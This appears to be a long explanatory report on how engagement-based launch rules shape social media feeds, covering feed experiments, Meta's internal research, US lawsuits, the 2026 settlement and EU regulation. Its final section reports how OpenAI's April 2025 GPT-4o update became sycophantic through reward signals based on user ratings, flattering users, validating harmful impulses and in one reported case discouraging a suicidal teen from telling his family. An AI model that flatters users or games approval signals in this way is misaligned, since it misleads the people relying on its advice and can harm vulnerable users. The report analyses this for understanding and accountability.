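A chronological feed still reflects the ranking it replaces, because people keep following accounts that the ranked feed introduced them to. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned X users in the United States to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effect of turning the ranking on as well as off.

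Among people who had been on the chronological feed, turning ranking on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. Turning ranking off had no significant effect on either. People who switched to the ranked feed had started following conservative activists, and people who left it kept following the accounts they already had. An experiment that only turns ranking off, as in 2020, could therefore miss an effect that ranking had years earlier. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits but can't rule this out.

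Turning X's ranking on or off did not significantly change users' wellbeing. The published estimates and p-values imply a 95% confidence interval for turning it on that runs from a loss of about 0.10 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.04. For turning it off, the interval runs from a loss of about 0.05 to a gain of about 0.03. The ranking may therefore have made people who were switched to it noticeably less happy or slightly happier, and the experiment was too small to tell which. The results do suggest that people already using the ranking would gain little from seven weeks without it.

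### What happens when people quit

Experiments in which people quit a platform test the whole product, because quitting removes the notifications, counters and messages from strangers along with the feed. The largest, from the same 2020 project, is *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), which enrolled 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. It paid a randomly chosen 27% to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and the rest to stay off for only the first of those weeks, so that everyone experienced deactivating an account.

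Afterward, the researchers asked how often in the past four weeks people had felt happy, depressed and anxious. A combined score improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.041 for people who left Instagram. The Instagram result was not statistically significant by the researchers' own threshold once they corrected for testing 61 outcomes. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the effect is equivalent to about four people in 100 feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy improve wellbeing by about 0.27 standard deviations on average.

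Seven earlier experiments, in which people gave up social media for at least a week, found an average improvement of 0.11. The largest had 1,955 participants. Small trials are more likely to be published when they find large effects, so that average is probably too high. In other trials, people cut back instead of quitting. Allcott and colleagues cite Hunt and colleagues (2018), who found that limiting use reduced loneliness and depression, and Thai and colleagues (2023), who found that emotionally distressed young people felt better about their appearance and weight after reducing their use.

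Participants' phones recorded how they spent the time they freed up. People who left Facebook freed up 37 minutes a day and spent about three-quarters of it on other apps. People who left Instagram freed up 20 minutes and spent all of it on other apps. The Instagram experiment therefore compares using Instagram with using TikTok, YouTube, web browsers and other apps, not with time offline. If rival companies' tests have produced similar products, a harm common to all of them would mostly not show up in this comparison.

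Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment. The participants knew what it was about and rated their own feelings. It also took place around a tense election, though the effects were not significantly larger among people who were more engaged in politics. Participants' friends did not leave with them, which matters a great deal for a product people use partly because everyone else does. A whole school or town that quit together might feel quite differently.

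A more basic difficulty in estimating r is that the gain from quitting Facebook in 2020 doesn't show whether the launches since 2005 made Facebook worse, made it better or made no difference. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used the staggered timing to estimate its effect on students. Access worsened their mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, more than the improvement from leaving Facebook in 2020. When it reached the colleges, Facebook had no news feed and had run few if any of the tests that later shaped it, so a social network can evidently make people a little unhappier before anyone optimizes it, perhaps by inviting comparison with other people.

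### Feeds rearranged by outsiders

In the newest experiments, researchers reorder posts on their own instead of comparing versions the company offers. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did this on X for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, using a browser extension that reordered the ranked feeds of 1,256 volunteers. They varied the volunteers' exposure to posts hostile to the other party or to democracy. Science Media Centre Spain reports that more exposure raised polarization and less exposure lowered it. The shift was about 2 points on a 100-point scale of warmth toward one's own party and the other one.

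Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election. They randomly assigned 9,386 adults to the platforms' own ranking or to one of five alternatives, most of which used language models to judge posts:

- One moved up posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups.
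- One replaced political posts with posts that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced them with political posts likely to interest supporters of both parties.
- One added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by 1.5 points. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing. Participants rated their recent experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on a short questionnaire.

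If Facebook and X had each shipped whatever raised time spent, Facebook would have rejected nearly all five alternatives. X would have shipped all but the version meant to interest both parties, the only one that reduced time spent there. The same kind of change therefore had opposite effects on engagement in different products, and r may well differ between them too. The results also mean that X's ranking at the time was not the best available for time spent, either because selection for that metric was incomplete or because X was ranking for something else.

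Results for hostile posts conflict in the same way. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts in 2022, people spent less time on the sites. In the 2024 experiment, which Beknazar-Yuzbashev also worked on, moving such posts down appeared to raise time on X. The first experiment hid posts while the second reordered them, and Twitter changed owners in between.

Reported experience declined mainly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes, which replaced or crowded out things people had chosen to follow. These changes made participants a little less partisan and their time on the platforms a little less pleasant. A critic who counts this as an improvement must be judging by the country's welfare rather than the user's own judgment, and r, as defined here, concerns only the user.

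These effects are all small, and only three of the ten outcomes that Stray and colleagues named in advance changed significantly. The extension worked on desktop computers, while most people scroll on phones. If a platform gave everyone the new ranking, politicians and publishers would probably adapt to it, as the Polish party adapted to Facebook's, so the effect could be much larger than in the experiment.

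### For whom, and for what content

None of these experiments measures r directly. A comparison of ranked and chronological feeds, like Twitter's holdout group, measures only the combined effect of the first ranking model and everything launched since. Deactivation experiments also include the effect of losing the friends, groups and family photographs on the platform. The experiments that rearranged feeds come closest to testing single changes, but outsiders proposed those changes, and r depends on what the companies' own teams propose.

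For the average adult, the results fit an r near zero about as well as a mildly negative one. Comparing whole feeds has an advantage over testing single launches because small losses have had years to add up. If ranking had done large average harm that people could recover from in a few weeks, turning it off on X should have produced a gain of more than 0.03 standard deviations, the most the data allow. Harm that lasts, or that comes through notifications or what people post, would not show up in that comparison.

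The evidence for a negative r is strongest for political posts on Twitter, where ranking showed people more anger and hostility than they said they wanted. The companies' own long-run experiments suggest the same for clickbait, and the losses eventually showed up in their metrics. Entertainment is different. Posts from entertainment accounts were about a fifth more common in X's ranked feed than in the chronological one, and the slight overall preference for ranked posts in the Twitter audit must have come from nonpolitical posts. A feed could therefore get better at amusing people and worse at informing them in the same year, under the same launch rule.

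Leaving Facebook may also have helped a few people much more than the average gain of 0.06 standard deviations suggests. Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference between heavier and lighter users, but they split the sample at the median, which would not isolate a group as small as the 1.3% of Americans who, according to Instagram's own research, spent 30 or more hours a week on Instagram.

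Leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 standard deviations (p = 0.002), more than twice the estimate for any other group. This fits the worry about young women and Instagram, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and a test of whether the groups differed gave a p-value of 0.062. Leaving Facebook, by contrast, led to larger gains among people over 35.

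Most of the lawsuits concern teenagers, but the large trials enrolled only adults, so these experiments provide almost no evidence about them. The nearest evidence is the result for women aged 18 to 24, which concerns Instagram as a whole and can't separate the effect of the launches from that of the rest of the product. Extending it to 14-year-olds requires a guess about whether younger users are more easily harmed. There are reasons to think they are, including Meta's internal finding that engagement drove the ranking of teenagers' feeds especially strongly. If r is negative for teenagers, that ranking would have exposed them to more of the effect than adults. There are many non-experimental studies of young people, but when Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, the estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong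 sign.

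## How long outsiders took to see and respond

Most of the experiments that bear on r came out years after the platforms had made the relevant changes. In the selection view, the timing matters almost as much as the results, because a company that decides on launches every two weeks can change its product a lot before anyone outside notices. Reaction time includes both the time outsiders take to describe a change in a product's behavior and the time from that description to a response that binds the company.

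A dated record needs to track three periods: the length of the company's test cycles, usually two weeks or less; the time until somebody described an effect, first inside the company and then outside it; and the time until a court or regulator forced a change. Meta is the best case to examine because lawsuits have revealed the dates of so much of its internal research.

### Meta from 2017 to 2026

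Instagram's staff were discussing research on excessive use in 2017, and a 2018 internal report classed autoplay and endless scroll as "addictive-like." Slides from 2019 and 2020 covered body image. According to one, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The public first saw these slides on September 14, 2021, when The Wall Street Journal published an article based on documents Frances Haugen had copied.

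Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had the problem, and that among girls struggling with eleven other issues, such as loneliness and anxiety, more said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The survey recorded girls' beliefs about Instagram's effect on them, so it gave Meta a reason to run an experiment but did not prove harm.

The first reactions were quick. Thirteen days after the article, Instagram paused its plans for a children's version. On November 18, 2021, a group of state attorneys general announced an investigation. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, trace the investigation to the newspaper reports. Almost two years later, on October 24, 2023, 29 of the states sued Meta, accusing it of deliberately designing features that addict children, hiding the risks, and collecting data on children under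 13 without their parents' consent.

Meta tried to end the case before trial, but in June 2026 a court refused its request for summary judgment, according to the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026). On August 10 an appeals court dismissed Meta's appeal under Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The two sides gave opening arguments in Oakland on August 18 and announced a settlement eight days later. They had been negotiating for more than two years, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

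| Stage | Days | Two-week cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article to state investigation | 65 | 5 |
| Investigation to lawsuit | 705 | 50 |
| Lawsuit to settlement | 1,037 | 74 |
| Journal article to settlement | 1,807 | 129 |

Companies run many tests at once, so 129 cycles represent far more than 129 decisions. If the company in the earlier worked example ran 1,000 feed tests a year and launched 83 of the changes, it would launch about 410 between the article and the settlement. If the effects kept adding up, users would lose about 11 points of welfare over that period with r at −0.2, or gain as much with r at +0.2.

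The cycle count also makes the product seem harder to target than it was. Facebook began autoplaying videos in 2013, and autoplay, like counts and push notifications were all still in place when the 2026 settlement restricted them, so regulators had years to act on these features.

Ranking weights are harder to regulate, because a rule about a particular weight could easily be out of date before anyone finished drafting it. Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero in September 2020, and the public learned only in October 2021 that the emoji had once counted for five likes. X changed its penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" four times between August and December 2026.

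### What slowed researchers

People outside Facebook could see fairly early that the feed had changed. In March 2019, fourteen months after the company announced its switch to "meaningful social interactions", NewsWhip, a firm that tracks public engagement figures, reported that the angry emoji had become the leading reaction on many large news pages. But outsiders could not tell from public counts whether the ranking was responsible or the news had become more upsetting. Finding out required comparing users with and without the new weights, and only Facebook had access to its experiment logs.

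Outsiders also had no access to holdout groups. Twitter set one up in 2016, but outsiders learned its results on political content only in 2021, when the company's own researchers published them. A team without a holdout group has to build a substitute. Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange feeds around the time of the 2024 election, and their results came out in 2026.

Working with the company doesn't remove the delay. The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram ended in December 2020, and the paper on chronological feeds appeared in July 2023, about 67 test cycles later. Peer review took some of that time, and analysis took more, since only Meta's employees could handle the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission".

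The feeds also changed during the research. Meta's emergency changes to the Facebook feed overlapped with the 2020 experiment, and Bagchi and colleagues published their objection in 2024. Gauthier and colleagues ran their X experiment in the summer of 2023 and published it in 2026, after X had released the code of a different ranking system. The result is still evidence about ranking feeds by engagement, but a regulator couldn't use it to prove what X's current feed does.

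Meanwhile the companies closed tools that outsiders had relied on. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023. In August 2024 Meta shut CrowdTangle, a tool journalists had used to see which public posts were spreading. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to researchers whose applications are accepted. It covers public posts and how many people viewed them, which is useful for studying misinformation but can't show what effect any launch had.

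### Knowing, telling and acting

The claim that governance fell behind combines several delays with different causes. About 39 cycles passed between the March 2020 slide on body image and the Journal's article, and another 129 passed between the article and the settlement, so less than a quarter of the total time passed before the public knew. Counting from the 2018 report on "addictive-like" features, the share before the article is at least 35%. Either way, most of the delay came after the first disclosure.

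Some of that later delay arose because outsiders still lacked information. Instagram launched "Take a Break", a feature that nudges people to close the app, in December 2021, within three months of the article. Ruwitch (2026) reports in *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* that in court in August 2026, the states accused Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, of publicly promoting the feature when very few teenagers used it. Parents could see that the feature existed, but Meta held the figures on how many teenagers had turned it on.

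Recommendations that led adults to children are the clearest case of insiders knowing first. By June 2019, Meta had an internal assessment showing that Instagram was recommending minors' accounts to groomers. In June 2023, four years and about 104 test cycles later, the Journal and academic researchers described how Instagram's recommendations connected pedophiles with one another and with people selling abuse material. They relied partly on test accounts and had no logs. New Mexico sued six months after that, which was slow only by the standards of a testing program. The state probably would have acted much sooner if Meta had published its assessment.

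Insiders did not always recognize problems quickly. Autoplay had been on Facebook for about five years when the 2018 report classed it as "addictive-like". A small average loss, like the one in the worked example, could go unnoticed inside the company for years because no single test would show it. Governance fell behind in a strong sense on ranking weights and on losses like these. For autoplay, notifications and the recommendation of teenagers to groomers, the company had information that outsiders lacked, and the courts then took years to act on what they had.

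### Europe's rules on data and design

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, was meant to shorten both kinds of delay. It requires them to assess their services' risks every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Few launches in a testing program would meet that threshold. In the worked example, the average launch lowers welfare by 0.026 points, so a company could assess every launch honestly and find that none was likely to have a critical impact.

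The Act also gives researchers who study risks to the public a right to request data that is already publicly accessible. Since October 29, 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data, and the preamble to the rules lists A/B test results as an example. A platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

This is the first legal route to the experiment archive, and it could show how launches affected whatever the company measured. It can't reveal r unless the company also measured welfare in its tests. Enforcement has been slow even for simpler requests. In October 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for the same failing.

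The Commission's cases on design have moved at roughly the pace of the American lawsuit.

| Case | Opened | Latest step | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite, rewards for watching | April 22, 2024 | Binding withdrawal, August 5, 2024 | 7.5 |
| TikTok, addictive design | February 19, 2024 | Preliminary finding, February 6, 2026 | 51 |
| Instagram and Facebook, addictive design | May 16, 2024 | Preliminary finding, July 10, 2026 | 56 |
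| TikTok, "For You" feed | February 19, 2024 | Preliminary finding, November 6, 2026 | 71 |

The TikTok Lite case shows that a regulator can keep up with a product under the right conditions. The app gave people points for watching and liking videos. The feature was new in Europe, anyone could see it, and TikTok could withdraw it without changing its main product. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and the withdrawal became binding 105 days after the case opened.

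The other cases concern the core of the business. In February 2026 the Commission found that infinite scroll could put people in "autopilot mode", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission reached a similar view of Instagram and Facebook, and asked Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis for this as contestable.

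The November finding concerns TikTok's ranking itself. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called it EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The Commission objected that the feed keeps offering more of whatever someone has watched, including videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. It also said that TikTok had identified some of these issues in its own risk assessments but had not analyzed them properly.

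By early December 2026 the Commission had made no final decision on addictive design. TikTok and Meta can respond to the evidence before it decides, and it could then fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

### What Meta agreed to

The American settlement took effect on August 27, 2026, when Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed it, the same day the parties filed it. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Meta will pay over ten years. PPC Land added up the exhibits and got a minimum of $12.19 billion and a maximum of $17.21 billion. Meta's own figure of about $18 billion apparently includes a separate deal with Texas, worth more than $1 billion according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Even at the maximum, Meta's average yearly payment would be less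 than 1% of its 2025 revenue.

Most of the product changes apply to users under 18 by default:

- A two-hour daily limit covers Facebook and Instagram together, and only a parent can loosen it.
- The apps are closed to teenagers from midnight to 6 a.m., apart from messages and settings.
- Push notifications stop during school hours and from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., with a few exceptions.
- Pauses interrupt use at 60 and 90 minutes.
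- Like counts are hidden, and teenagers can't use filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, the ban Mark Zuckerberg once called "overbearing".

The limit excludes messaging and videos of 22 minutes or more. Meta must also let teenagers choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow, and must offer it again every 90 days unless they turn the reminders off. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University calls this a missed opportunity because few people change their default settings. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineering director, objects that the deal "allows Meta to define harm". In an interview for *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026), he compares the limit to rationing cigarettes.

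Meta pays about 30% of the money only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent time limits and age checks and the most profitable of them also pay the states. If these rivals accept the limits, Meta's own tighten to one hour per app and a block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. If they don't, the two-hour limit and the midnight block expire after five years. These terms try to address the competition that makes any one company reluctant to make its feed easier to leave, but the outcome depends partly on companies that never signed.

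The earliest product deadlines, for the pauses and the chronological option, fall in late December 2026. Individuals and school districts can still pursue their own cases. The settlement also closed off a source of evidence, because the trial had been due to run into October with Zuckerberg among the expected witnesses. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Jackson that she would have preferred the public to hear more of what Meta knew and when.

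### Whether the terms reach the launch rule

The reported terms don't specify which metrics Meta may use to decide what to ship. The two-hour limit still affects the launch rule indirectly, because a test can't measure extra minutes that the limit prevents. In an invented example, without the limit, 60% of teenagers would use the apps for 40 minutes a day, 30% for 90 minutes and 10% for 200 minutes. The table shows the average gain in daily minutes that a test would measure for three possible changes.

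| Change | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the apps 10% longer | +7.1 | +5.1 |
| The heaviest group uses them 10% longer | +2.0 | 0 |
| The lightest group uses them 4 minutes longer | +2.4 | +2.4 |

The limit therefore removes the reward for changes that work by keeping the heaviest teenage users on longer. Changes that draw in lighter users score as well as before, and so would a change that brings every teenager back each morning, because the number of days a user is active doesn't depend on minutes. The limit doesn't apply to adults or outside the United States, and teenagers are a minority of users. If Meta tests a change on everyone, adults' extra minutes could still be enough for it to pass.

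The independent auditor has "expansive access to information and resources", according to Ruwitch, and can speak directly to the attorneys general. That access might include experiment logs, but the tasks described so far are to check safeguards, such as whether age checks work and whether Meta is finding teenagers' second accounts. Meta will also fund an independent research foundation and share data with it from users who consent, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement*. That data could help researchers see how teenagers use the apps, but they would need test results to tell which launches changed that use.

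The Commission's demands on TikTok come closer. According to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026), the Commission wants the company to give more weight to users' explicit preferences and stop relying on viewing time to recommend videos. This would change the ranking formula, but not necessarily how TikTok chooses the rest of it. A team could drop the viewing-time prediction, try fifty sets of weights on likes, follows and shares, and launch whichever set kept people watching longest, so the formula would still be selected for viewing time.

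Changing the rule can reduce the loss more than speeding up the legal process. In the worked example, adding a precisely measured welfare metric to the protected list cut the loss from 2.2 points per 1,000 tests to 0.8. Over the five years between the Journal's article and the settlement, that would have reduced the total loss from about 11 points to 4. Without the metric, regulators would have had to finish in under two years to keep the loss to 4 points.

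The settlement has one provision of this sort, which covers the pauses. Meta must give the auditor data on how the pauses perform among teenagers who average more than 60 and more than 90 minutes a day. To be presumed compliant, it must run a documented assessment, consider changes, and either make them or record why it didn't. An effective pause would fail an ordinary test based on time spent, because it shortens visits. The settlement requires Meta to keep the pause and explain its decisions to someone outside the company, but it doesn't require this when Meta changes the ranking of a teenager's feed.

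## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default language model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT by then, and OpenAI revised the model several times a year. The April update made GPT-4o strikingly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company published two accounts of why it had shipped the update within eight days, though no court or regulator required it to. Those accounts and the reporting that followed make this the best-documented case of a launch rule applied to a chatbot.

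### How OpenAI built the update

Companies first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it to give useful answers, a stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage for ChatGPT. The model first imitates good answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI rates them with a set of reward signals, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the finished model, much as the weights on replies and likes shape a feed on X.

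OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers typically tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. The April update combined changes to the model's use of feedback, its memory and the freshness of its data, among others. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI had a reasonable case for adding it, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

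OpenAI initially said that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company hasn't published the weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.70 on the primary signal and 0.50 on the thumbs signal, and a flattering answer scores 0.60 and 0.75. Training favors the flattering answer because its total is higher, 1.35 to 1.20.

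| Reward formula | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.70 | 0.60 | Candid |
| Thumbs signal added with a weight of 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.825 | Candid |
| Another change cuts the primary signal's weight to 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.42 | Candid |
| Both changes | 0.64 | 0.645 | Flattering |

An engineer who tested either change alone would find nothing wrong. The margin in the last row is tiny but can still change the model's behavior a lot, because training repeats the comparison many times.

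Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler cause in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that teams at OpenAI analyzed the update and found that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. In the example, a thumbs weight above 0.4 would favor flattery even without the other change.

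### The decision to launch

Engineers had made many versions of the update, and OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. It then A/B tested these on a small share of users. Staff came to call the winning version HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had introduced close tracking of use in early 2023, over some colleagues' objections. Daily and weekly return rates had since become an important measure.

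In its own, vaguer account, OpenAI says that the people who tried the model seemed to like it, and lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests record. The report about daily return therefore depends on what the four employees said, and the size of the gain isn't public.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test questions on math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
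| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the update |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences, usage | Positive |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it was slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not made that work part of the launch process. It had little excuse for not testing for sycophancy, because its published guidelines for model behavior already discouraged it and its competitor Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022.

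The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers saw the problem. OpenAI said nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

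If the newspaper is right, employees had identified the fault by name. OpenAI says that it considered holding the update back but launched because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It later called this the wrong decision. Neither account establishes whether the people who decided to launch had seen the Slack discussion or only a general complaint that the model felt odd, so it is unclear how far they chose the flattery.

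The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day.

### What training did and what the test did

Training produced the flattery by making the model more likely to give answers that users would approve of, including flattering ones. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted this, and the company would presumably have launched HH just as readily if better jokes had produced the same scores. By the definition used for feeds, the flattery was an undirected side effect of the reward signals.

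The A/B test compared finished models, so it couldn't make any of them more flattering. It failed by letting a flattering model, HH, through and counting the flattery as a gain, since HH reportedly did better on thumbs-ups, preferences and return visits. The test may also have made the outcome worse by selecting the most flattering of the handful of candidates, but this can't be checked because OpenAI hasn't published how the others behaved.

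Thumbs-ups were an especially weak test of whether the model had improved, because OpenAI had also trained the model to get them. A model trained this way should score well whether it gets approval through good answers or through compliments. Return visits are more independent evidence, but people also return to a chatbot that praises them.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to April 29, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer test might therefore have caught it, as with Facebook's clickbait filters, but the public complaints came within two days, far sooner than any of those reversals. A more likely reason the A/B test missed the problem is that it recorded only the reactions of the people receiving the praise. Praise for a bad idea can please the person who had it but look ridiculous to anyone who sees a screenshot.

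Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the critics as OpenAI's most vocal users, so the average user may have still liked HH. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether its usage metrics fell after the full rollout. If they didn't, the company withdrew the update despite its metrics, as Microsoft did with the Bing bug.

### Changes that "looked beneficial individually"

OpenAI writes that each of the combined changes "had looked beneficial individually". This case shares a cause with drift in feeds, since in both, the measure used to approve each change left out what went wrong.

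But they failed in different ways. The losses in the feed example were too small for an ordinary test to detect, whereas OpenAI combined its changes before the A/B test, and their joint effect was large enough for outside users to notice over a weekend. More test users would only have made OpenAI more confident in a misleading result. The changes to GPT-4o may also have done little harm until they were combined, while the losses in the feed example added up one by one.

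The updates before April are a closer parallel to slow drift than the April update itself. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a series of updates earlier in 2025 had increased use of ChatGPT and made it act more like a friend and confidant. In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders were getting strange emails from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as nobody ever had. After the April update, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

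### A quick rollback to a flattering version

Many of the answers that users shared were funny. Willison (2025) reproduces one in which GPT-4o called a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius"; the Reddit user who posted it said the chatbot had also advised investing $30,000. The chatbot told another user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. But OpenAI found that the model was also validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

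By Sunday, April 27, the company had recognized the problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours and, according to The Decoder (2025), reached free users before paying users.

The episode lasted about five days, while the states' case against Meta took years. OpenAI could move quickly because the fault was obvious, the old version was still available, and the company lost little by restoring it.

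The restored version, a March update that staff called GG, was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose its gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI's May post describes the restored version as "more balanced", which it was compared with HH. GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, about 100 days after the rollback. GPT-5 was less validating and more willing to push back on delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

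The worst version therefore lasted days, while a milder one that drew fewer complaints lasted months.

### Documented cases and claims about cause

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Their article documents what the chatbot told some of the people it profiles, including telling an accountant that he was living in a computer simulation. The count includes any crises that would have happened anyway. HH was live for only a few days, so most of the harm can't be attributed to it.

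OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had studied the question in late 2024, surveying more than 4,000 users and following 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but heavy use could be a cause or a result of loneliness.

After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would have shown these signs without a chatbot. Because the rate is so low, an ordinary A/B test is a poor tool for detecting such harm. If an update raised the rate by a fifth, from 70 users in 100,000 to 84, a test with 100,000 users in each group would show a difference of about 14 people, barely larger than its standard error of about 12. Among the 800 million people using ChatGPT each week by late 2025,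 the same increase would mean about 112,000 more people showing these signs. In April 2025 OpenAI wasn't measuring the rate, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

The best-known death is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents filed the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) on August 26, alleging defective design, failure to warn and negligence. According to Fortune (2025), they claim that OpenAI put continued engagement and session length ahead of his safety.

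OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said in a court filing that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. His conversations about suicide began before the April update, so the case concerns GPT-4o in general rather than HH.

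*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. The states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was manipulating users to raise engagement and build dependency. The known facts of the April update partly support this, since OpenAI launched a sycophantic model after a test in which more people reportedly came back, but they don't show that OpenAI trained the model to be sycophantic in order to raise engagement or build dependency. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, families with cases in San Francisco were still waiting at the end of 2026 to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible.

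### An earlier signal on Reddit

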